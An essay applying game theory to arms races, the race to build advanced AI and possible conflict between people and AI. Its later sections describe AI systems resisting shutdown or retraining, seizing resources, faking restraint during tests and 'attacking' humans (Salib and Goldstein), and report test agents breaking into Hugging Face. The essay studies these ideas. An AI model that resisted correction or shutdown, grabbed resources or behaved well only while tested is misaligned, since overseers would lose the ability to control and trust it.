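Making mistakes rarer reduces conflict less than one would expect. If peaceful moves look hostile only 1 percent of the time, conflicts start less often, but hostility becomes stronger evidence of bad intent, and the groups wait 14 rounds before they try again. Two normal groups are in conflict about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent when mistakes are five times as common. As mistakes become rarer still, the figure approaches 6 percent, and it falls to zero only if mistrust shrinks as well. Kydd expected spirals between security seekers to become a smaller share of all conflicts as information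 improved, but that doesn't follow in this model.

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil war in 1851 and at least six more by 1902. After four calmer decades, a far worse conflict began in 1948 and ended with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that hard-liners, including the Conservative leader Laureano Gómez, arranged the agreement, so softer aims don't explain it. The pattern fits the cycles in their model, although exhaustion or a change in what the parties stood to gain could produce a similar one.

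The permanent trap depends on the assumption that neither side cares about the future. A state that did care might risk a peaceful move to find out whether the other would return it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that some leaders break such cycles because they look further ahead or can act in ways that are hard to misread. They cite Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, until then a symbol of apartheid.

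## Arms races between actors who know each other's aims, 1993 to 2020

In the models of Kydd, Baliga and Sjöström, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky, states arm because they are unsure what their rivals want, believe or have seen. Fearon showed in 1995 that rational states can go to war without this uncertainty. Other models explain why states without it might also keep paying for arms year after year.

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modeled two states that repeatedly decide how to divide limited resources between military power and things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. Powell found conditions under which neither attacks. Peace then requires each state to have enough arms to make attacking it unprofitable.

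In a simplified example, states A and B each have an income of 100 a year. The winner of a war would rule both countries and have no rival left to arm against, but war damage would leave it with only 120 a year. The loser would get nothing. A state planning an attack can spend a whole year's income on arms before the other reacts. If the defender normally spends *a* on arms, the attack succeeds with probability 100/(100 + 3*a*). Both states are patient enough to ignore the one-year sacrifice.

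| Each side's yearly arms spending | Yearly value of peace | Yearly value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 | 92 |
| 15 | 85 | 83 |
| 30 | 70 | 63 |
| 60 | 40 | 43 |

Peace holds if each side spends between about 12 and 54. Below that range, conquest is too easy. Above it, peace is so expensive that a state would rather risk a war that would let it stop arming. Both sides would prefer a peace without arms, but neither can safely disarm alone.

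If the winner were left with 130 a year instead of 120, each side would have to spend about 23 to keep the peace. At 140, no level of spending would be enough. Powell concluded that anarchy has little or no significance peculiar to international politics. In the example, anarchy stays the same, while the value of conquest determines how much each side must spend to keep the peace and whether any amount is enough.

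### Arms as bargaining power

In Powell's model, states arm to avoid conquest, but a state can also use arms to get its way without fighting. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms help determine how disputed issues are settled, and states cooperate by limiting their arms.

Suppose two states each have a yearly income of 100, of which 60 is a half share of a disputed 120. They divide the disputed income each year in proportion to their spending on arms. If both spend 10, each gets 60. A state that raises its spending to 20 gets 80, so it gains 20 at an extra cost of 10. Its rival has the same reason to spend more. The competition levels off when each spends 30, because any further spending would cost more than it brings in. Each still gets half the disputed income but has 70 left after paying for its arms.

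Because the states meet every year, they can do better by agreeing to spend 15 each, which leaves each with 85. A state that cheated could gain about 5 in the first year, but it would lose 15 in every later year if its rival went back to spending 30. Jervis thought such cooperation possible in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Disarming completely would leave each state with 100. But once spending falls below about 12, a state gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Fearon called this limit the "war constraint". In the example, an agreement can save each side at most about 18 of the 30 it would otherwise spend.

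| Change to the example | Least each side must spend |
|---|---|
| None | 12.3 |
| The winner of a war is left with 130 a year | 22.8 |
| Each unit of the defender's arms counts twice as much | 4.2 |
| An attacker can spend only 50 before the other side reacts | 4.2 |

The last two changes have the same effect because a shorter head start is as useful to a defender as stronger defenses.

### Races that stop

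Unlike soldiers, who must be paid every year, warships and missiles last once they are built. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, pointed out that arms in Powell's model do not accumulate, and he built a model in which they do. In each period, two states choose whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. Each state knows how much the other values its territory.

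If *m* is 2, both states build twice and stop. With one unit each, a state that built alone would have two units against one and could win. With two each, it would have only three against two, which is not enough. If *m* is 3, they stop after one unit, and if it is 1.1, they stop after 11. The race gets longer as *m* gets closer to 1, and at 1 it never ends.

Neither side in such a race becomes more afraid or learns anything about the other, and both can foresee where it will end, although from outside it looks like a spiral because both build arms in every period. If reaching the end would be too expensive, they fight at the start. In a version where the chance of victory rises gradually with arms, the race stops at a higher level of arms if states are greedier, war is less damaging, offense is stronger, or a sudden build-up is harder to detect.

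Fearon also considered a greedy state facing a security seeker, each knowing the other's aims. The security seeker wants enough arms to deter an attack, but the greedy state has no reason to pay for weapons that its rival will match. If the greedy state is not going to build, however, the security seeker can save its money, which gives the greedy state a reason to build. In equilibrium, each therefore builds with some probability. If only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions. The security seeker builds more on average, so an outsider judging them by their arsenals would probably mistake it for the aggressor.

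Fearon separated this reasoning from the security dilemma. He grouped the dilemma with the spiral and deterrence models, which concern what arming reveals about a state's aims. In his main model, the states already know each other's aims. They arm because each would gain from taking the other's territory, which makes both greedy in the sense used here. If the winner in the first example were left with 100 a year or less, neither state would have a reason to attack an unarmed neighbor. These models therefore do not show that two security seekers who are sure of each other's aims would arm.

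### Why war remains possible

Powell's states take turns, so each can respond to the other's arms before they change again. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (working paper 2007, published 2009), both states choose their arms at the same time, see each other's arms, and then decide whether to fight. In their model, if the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, the states can't settle on any fixed level of arms, and there is always some chance of war.

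Suppose each state has an income of 100 per round and values each round half as much as the one before. The winner of a war gets half the loser's income from then on, the loser gets nothing, and fighting costs each side 30. A state can choose one of three levels of arms, called "dove", "deterrent" and "hawk". A hawk always defeats a dove, but the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning when a hawk fights a deterrent or a deterrent fights a dove.

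| Level | Arms spending | How often a state chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | 17% |
| Deterrent | 10 | 75% |
| Hawk | 15 | 8% |

With these numbers, only a hawk that meets a dove will attack. If both states always chose the deterrent level, either could disarm and save 10 without provoking an attack. If both disarmed, either could gain by becoming a hawk. If both were hawks, either could save 5 by dropping to the deterrent level, which is enough to prevent an attack. In the only equilibrium, each state varies its choice unpredictably. War then breaks out in about one round in 36, so the chance of war within 25 rounds is roughly even.

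Governments presumably do not choose their armies at random. Jackson and Morelli suggested that a state may have reasons for its choice that its rival can't observe, or that the percentages may describe the mix of armies in a world of many countries. In either case, a state knows what its rival wants but not how it has armed this time.

In this model, war can become less likely when hawks need to spend less on aggression. If a hawk had to spend only 12, war would break out in one round in 90, because states would disarm less often. Jackson and Morelli also found that if states can sometimes reach a binding settlement after seeing each other's arms, war becomes rarer but hawks become more common. They thought this matched records of arms and conflict from 1816 to 2000, but so much else changed in that period that the match is weak evidence for their explanation.

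### What an inspector learns

If the danger comes from weapons that a rival can build before anyone notices, the obvious remedy is inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state can let inspectors in. If the inspectors would catch any cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other, even if both are greedy.

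Inspectors may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. An agreement therefore has to give them a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, without letting them learn anything that would make it worthwhile for the inspecting state to attack or start an arms race.

Suppose A wants to inspect B. B would gain 30 by cheating unnoticed and lose 20 if caught, so A needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching B to deter cheating. The agreement is worth 50 to A, while a war is worth 100 times A's chance of winning, minus 20 for the losses from fighting. A will therefore keep the agreement only if its chance of winning is no more than 70 percent.

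| Inspection | A's chance of catching B | A's chance of winning if B has few secrets nearby | A's chance of winning if B has many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Visits to one factory | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Any place at any time | 95% | 75% | 90% |

Factory visits meet both requirements if B has few secrets near the factory, but no form of inspection does if it has many. Both states would be better off with an agreement, yet they can fail to reach one even when neither misunderstands the other.

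How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the weapon. The great powers could limit battleships in 1922 without inspectors because the ships were huge and took years to build, so spies would notice any serious cheating. Small weapons, and weapons that resemble civilian goods, require closer inspection. The severity also depends on what else is at the site, since inspecting a civilian reactor usually reveals less about a country's defenses than inspecting a military base does.

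Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles of that range. The missiles were on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the inspectors would look for weaknesses in its weapons. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

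In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Some cheating might still go unnoticed, but the risk to military secrets was much smaller. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

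Gorbachev was making other concessions in these years, so growing trust may have helped. But the two sides kept arguing about inspection after they had settled the treaty's other terms, as one would expect if inspection was the main obstacle. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, according to the research institute HCSS (2024).

Coe and Vaynman drew their cases from arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, not how much spending better inspection could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must also be willing to make a deal, and that each wants the best terms for itself. Limits may also be expensive for civilians, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe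 (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*. Between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles would have made it easier to check for mechanized armies, but at a great cost to the civilian economy.

### Which remedies fit which causes

The right remedy depends on why a state is arming.

| Why a rational state arms | Does it help to learn the rival's aims? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| It doubts that its rival is peaceful | Yes, if the rival is peaceful | Concessions that a greedy state would refuse to make |
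| Striking first brings a large advantage | Not by itself | Forces that can survive an attack |
| Both sides want the same prize | No | Stronger defenses, costlier war, or arms limits that respect the war constraint |
| Its rival could build weapons in secret | Not if the rival would gain by cheating | Inspection that reveals little else |

Information about aims affects only the first of these causes. In the Powell example, the two governments would spend just as much on arms if they opened all their archives, because each already knows that the other would profit from conquest. More information can even end a peace that depended on one side's mistaken belief that the other was harmless.

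Proof of good intentions also reassures a state less when striking first brings a large advantage, because the proof doesn't make the state's forces any harder to destroy. A state that is certain of its neighbor's aims may still worry that the neighbor will strike first.

The remedies can also work against each other. Inspectors who count missiles may learn where they are, which makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. In Fearon's 1995 example, no peaceful split remains once the first striker's chance of winning rises from 55 to 70 percent. If mutual inspections caused that rise, two states that opened their bases to prevent cheating would have given each other a reason to strike first.

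## States and companies competing to build advanced AI, 2013 to 2026

A government that builds warships mainly endangers its rivals, but a government or company that hurries to build advanced AI may also endanger itself, because it has less time to make sure that the system will do what its builders want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest value of skill minus care finishes first. If the winner's care is 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

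A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, skill decides most races and skimping on safety gains a team little.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. If both take complete care, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team expects the other to take complete care, its best choice is to lower its own care to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival's best reply is about 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and so on until both settle at a care level of 0.5. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team's expected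 payoff falls to 0.25. Both would gain from an agreement to be careful, but either would break it if it could, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cutting care by a small amount *δ* raises a team's chance of winning by *δ*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of care. It also adds a risk of *δ* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* if there are *n* teams. Care settles where these two effects balance, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete care if that value is more than 1. Care therefore falls as the number of teams increases or as they become more hostile to each other.

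What teams know about each other's skill also matters. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If everyone's skill is public, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so at full enmity a team that is 0.3 ahead has a care level of only 0.3. When enmity is low, though, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill. More teams can also make the race slightly safer if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill, *µ*, at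 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team is less likely to win among five.

In Kydd's work, information about a rival's peaceful aims can end a spiral, but in the competition to build AI, information about a rival's progress can do harm. A company that publishes its models' test scores shows competitors how close they are, but not whether it would exploit a lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams with high enmity might do better to keep their progress secret, but noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

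### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

The model leaves out what the winner could do to the losers, which depends on the offense-defense balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this balance can change as both sides invest more, even if technology and terrain stay the same. Most earlier definitions treated it as fixed for a given period.

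The main example is the search for "zero days", flaws in software that its makers and users do not know about. Suppose a system has 10 flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it.

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
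| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 |

When an attacker and a defender each search software a little, they tend to find different flaws, which helps the attacker. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a border and large ones can cover it. Missile defense probably works differently, since doubling both the missiles and the interceptors lets about twice as many missiles through.

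If AI makes searching for flaws easier, an evenly matched race could therefore make both sides less safe at first and safer later. The table's last two rows show why neither side would want to fall behind during the race. An attacker that spends twice the defender's effort finds six times as many usable flaws as one that spends half the defender's effort. Fear of falling behind can make a security seeker race, although two security seekers could also agree to share tools for finding flaws in their own software.

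The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Defenders benefit if AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous and drew no conclusion about arms races.

Recent events show how capable AI attackers have become, but not whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. To judge which side AI helps more, one would also need to know how many of the weaknesses the same agents could have found for Hugging Face beforehand, and how quickly its staff could have fixed them. Some writers recommend developing kinds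 of AI that favor defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think more research is needed on whether and how this could work.

### Which game the competitors are in

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will soon do work much more cheaply than people can check it. A company that skips the checking keeps the savings, while much of the harm from faulty work falls on others. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose skipping the checks saves a company 3 and causes harm of 4, which it shares equally with one competitor. If both check, each gets 0. If only one skips, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both skip, each gets −1. Each company therefore gains 1 by skipping, whatever the other does.

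A government can change this game by making each company pay for all the harm it causes. A company would then lose 1 overall by skipping the check, so it would check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind, but no court can impose them on rival states. Jervis's offense-defense balance has no clear counterpart in their argument, because neither company attacks the other. His other variable, differentiation, does have one, because outsiders who can't afford to check a product can't tell a careful company from a careless one.

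Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are concerned with states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which includes the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

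1. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished.
2. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. It would also have to improve very fast to give a decisive lead, which would leave little time to learn to control it.
3. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions.

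Katzke and Futerman think a state could race to build advanced AI without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals expected to win. They consider secrecy unlikely because the project would need enormous data centers. If rivals can steal the leading state's work, it gains no lead, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

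They conclude that the race is a Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. By Jervis's fraction, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent confident that the other will. They infer that even very imperfect inspection could be good enough.

However, another of their examples requires much more confidence that the other side will hold back. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would too. The examples differ mainly in what racing is worth when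 the other side also races. It is worth almost nothing in the payoff table, but in the second example the United States is sure to finish first, so racing turns out well nine times in ten whatever China does. A government that thinks it is ahead and can control what it builds will find the second example more realistic.

The argument also depends on both states being security seekers. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, a disaster is worth 0, and safely dominating its rivals is worth *V* to a government. For a security seeker that already feels safe, *V* is also 10, so any risk of disaster makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A government that values dominance at 15 will race alone unless it puts the chance of disaster above one third, and for that government the race may be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic,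 who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They argue that a rival would have reason to fear such a project even if its backers meant only to protect themselves.

Jervis's two variables, the balance between offense and defense and whether the two can be told apart, both point to his doubly dangerous world. A decisive advantage for whoever finishes first is an extreme advantage for offense. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, any finished superintelligence would serve for both protection and attack, so a state could prove that it was peaceful only by not building one. They are hopeful about differentiation because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI, but Jervis's distinction is between means of protection and means of attack.

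Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They cite Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. They warn that a race could start an intense security dilemma, let a rival overtake the United States, lead to war, or end with people losing control of AI. They hold that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race, which implies the same ranking as a Stag Hunt. But they doubt that either country would readily attack the other's data centers, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

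By one account, nobody knows where the offense-defense balance lies, and AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. Acharya and Ramsay modeled this kind of shared doubt, so published tests that both governments trusted might help more than private assurances.

Rendall and colleagues consider it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies, which gain from policies that favor speed.

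If he is right, American fear of China is largely mistaken, and reading the evidence better would remove the main reason to race. Chinese statements are weak evidence, because a state that was racing would have reason to hide that. The chip sales are stronger evidence about the United States, since a government that expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage would probably not sell its rival the means to win. A mistaken belief can still start a real race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join one if the story becomes widely believed, and in a Stag Hunt it would be right to join.

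### What companies and governments did in 2026

Many proposals to slow AI development depend on others slowing down too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the calls for international limits or a worldwide moratorium. In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

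A company's request that others slow down is weak evidence that it would slow down too. A company in a Stag Hunt would ask sincerely, but a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also ask, because it gains when its rivals slow down. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because a company that planned to cut corners would be more reluctant to be observed. But a company could let evaluators in and still develop its models as fast as before.

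American companies could also ask their own government to hold all of them to the same pace. President Trump has resisted this. In September, after the calls to slow down, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said the technology needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and asked researchers to depart from the "default path".

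The American and Chinese governments did begin to talk, though an earlier attempt in Geneva in 2024 had produced little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, says the Geneva talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to relax its limits on chip exports. The institute also opposes any deal that would trade chips for Chinese safety commitments.

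In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the narrower aim of keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Negotiators discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

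On September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

In a November speech, Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military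 decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. They cover dangers that both sides want to avoid whichever game they are in, such as theft by terrorists or accidental war. The warning channel could still matter, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model a single misread move can start a conflict between two peaceful states. If a Chinese AI system attacked an American network by accident, Washington would learn what had happened from a prompt warning, and Beijing would learn why Washington was alarmed. Washington would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident.

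### What either side could check

An agreement to limit development would need inspection, and Coe and Vaynman showed that inspection can harm a state's security more than it helps. The difficulty depends on what the agreement covers, and Katzke and Futerman think it is manageable for superintelligence. Satellites can already detect the large data centers that a project would need, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide more evidence. Katzke and Futerman also suggest keeping the computers that train superintelligence apart from those that run military AI, so that an inspector of one learns little about the other.

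| What an agreement might cover | How a rival could check | What checking would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centers | Satellites, electricity use, chip supplies | Little, because rivals can see the sites anyway |
| Training more advanced systems in them | Auditors, controls built into chips | Exposure of company secrets, and of military work that shares the site |
| Testing systems before release | Outside evaluators | Disclosure of how advanced the systems are |
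| Keeping people in charge of military decisions | Access to command systems | Exposure of what a state most needs to hide |

The promise reported from Shenzhen is therefore the hardest of these to check, and a government could change the software after the inspectors left. Limits on data centers are the easiest to check, but they may not last. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to allow this eventually.

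Testing also brings back the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified, because evaluators who report to both sides reveal who is ahead and by how much. If the leader is far ahead, it learns that it can slow down without losing its lead. If the rival is close behind, the leader has a reason to hurry unless the agreement also stops the rival from catching up. In both cases the rival learns that it is behind, and if it believes that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage, it may have a reason to attack while it still can.

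## AI systems that acquire resources, 2008 to 2026

Some researchers expect that advanced AI systems could become parties to a conflict, as well as tools or prizes in one, with goals that their makers did not intend. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Even with no other goal, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games once it is off. It also has a reason to acquire computers, which would let it look further ahead, and money to buy them.

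The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, including survival, better technology and more resources, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system's ability is no reason to expect it to be benign.

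In the terms used for states, a system that resists shutdown only to finish a limited task resembles a security seeker, because it would leave people alone if they left it running. A system that can always use more resources, like Omohundro's chess robot, is a greedy actor, even if it has no interest in harming anyone. A promise not to switch it off would remove one reason for conflict, but the system would still have a reason to compete with people for resources.

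### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another, and a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. They consider every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states, so that they don't have to pick a particular goal.

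Suppose a robot that cares about the long run can shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, and shutting down is best in six of them. If the robot can acquire a computer that lets it reach nine other states instead of three, shutting down is best in a tenth of the assignments. In general, under the theorem's conditions, the best action in most assignments is one that keeps more outcomes available.

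The theorem concerns optimal behavior and gives every goal the same weight. But companies don't pick goals at random, and a system trained to answer a question and stop may simply stop. Turner has since warned against treating the result as evidence about the systems that companies train. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between buying a computer and stealing one, so it can't show by itself that most goals lead to conflict with people.

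Two philosophers have since tested the idea with decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased toward choices that leave more choices open later, and toward keeping the same desires, but not toward the other means on Bostrom's list. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim but doubted how much it predicts, because which of two options gives an agent more power often depends on what the agent wants. He thought it would predict better for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which makes the argument weakest for systems that people can still easily control.

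### What acquisition reveals about aims

Jervis observed that others can't tell a security seeker from an aggressor when both buy the same weapons. If instrumental convergence holds, AI systems pose the same problem. Suppose an observer thinks that 20 percent of advanced systems are hostile, and that hostile systems always acquire resources when they can. If benign systems do so 90 percent of the time, seeing a system acquire resources should raise the observer's estimate that it is hostile only to 22 percent, compared with 50 percent for the neighbor that armed.

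If nearly every goal leads an AI system to acquire resources, then acquisition is not strong evidence of hostility. But an observer may still have good reason to act, because a hostile system can do more harm with more computers and money. A shutdown that wasn't justified at a 20 percent chance of hostility may be justified at 22 percent, mostly because the potential harm has grown.

Restraint is better evidence of a system's intentions only if it is hard to fake. A hostile system that expects to become stronger loses little by waiting, so good behavior during a short test is weak evidence. Unlike governments dealing with rivals, developers can try to build systems that take no more than a task requires and accept being switched off. If outsiders could check which systems were of this kind, a system that kept acquiring resources would stand out.

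### Salib and Goldstein's Prisoner's Dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, contains the best-developed model of conflict between people and AI. It considers a system that reasons strategically, has moderate power, and has goals that partly conflict with those of people. People can switch off a weaker system whenever they like, and a far stronger one may have nothing to fear from them. The argument requires that the system respond to incentives, but not that it be conscious.

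Under current law, AI systems are property. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company will want to delete or retrain the first system, and courts and police will take the company's side. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to act against anyone who would help the company. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as human "attacks", and assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a partial success would invite retaliation.

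Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking is better by 1,000 if the other side attacks and by 2,000 if it doesn't, so both attack, although both would be better off in peace.

Whether each side prefers conquest to peace depends on how much it would gain from having everything. An AI that wants only to finish designing a vaccine gains nothing from taking everything else, so it will prefer peace if conquest is at all risky. For that system the game is a Stag Hunt, and people who could verify its aims would have no reason to fear it. The human payoffs aren't fixed either. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company keeps most of the benefit of a shutdown while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.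 A government could change that by regulating the company, but no authority can regulate a rival state.

Salib and Goldstein reject two remedies. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because the AI already expects to be deleted. A right not to be shut down fails because people can't credibly promise to respect it as the system grows more capable. Such a right also benefits the AI only at people's expense, so in many cases it would not change the two sides' incentives enough.

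In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Without enforceable contracts, a sale is a small Prisoner's Dilemma. In their example, each party gets 3 if both perform, but a party that takes the goods or money and gives nothing back gets 5. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both perform.

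Humans and AIs can't rule out war by contract, because the winner could destroy the court that would enforce it. But they can make ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. Each bargain is small enough to enforce, and a party that attacks loses all later ones. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into small ones for much the same reason.

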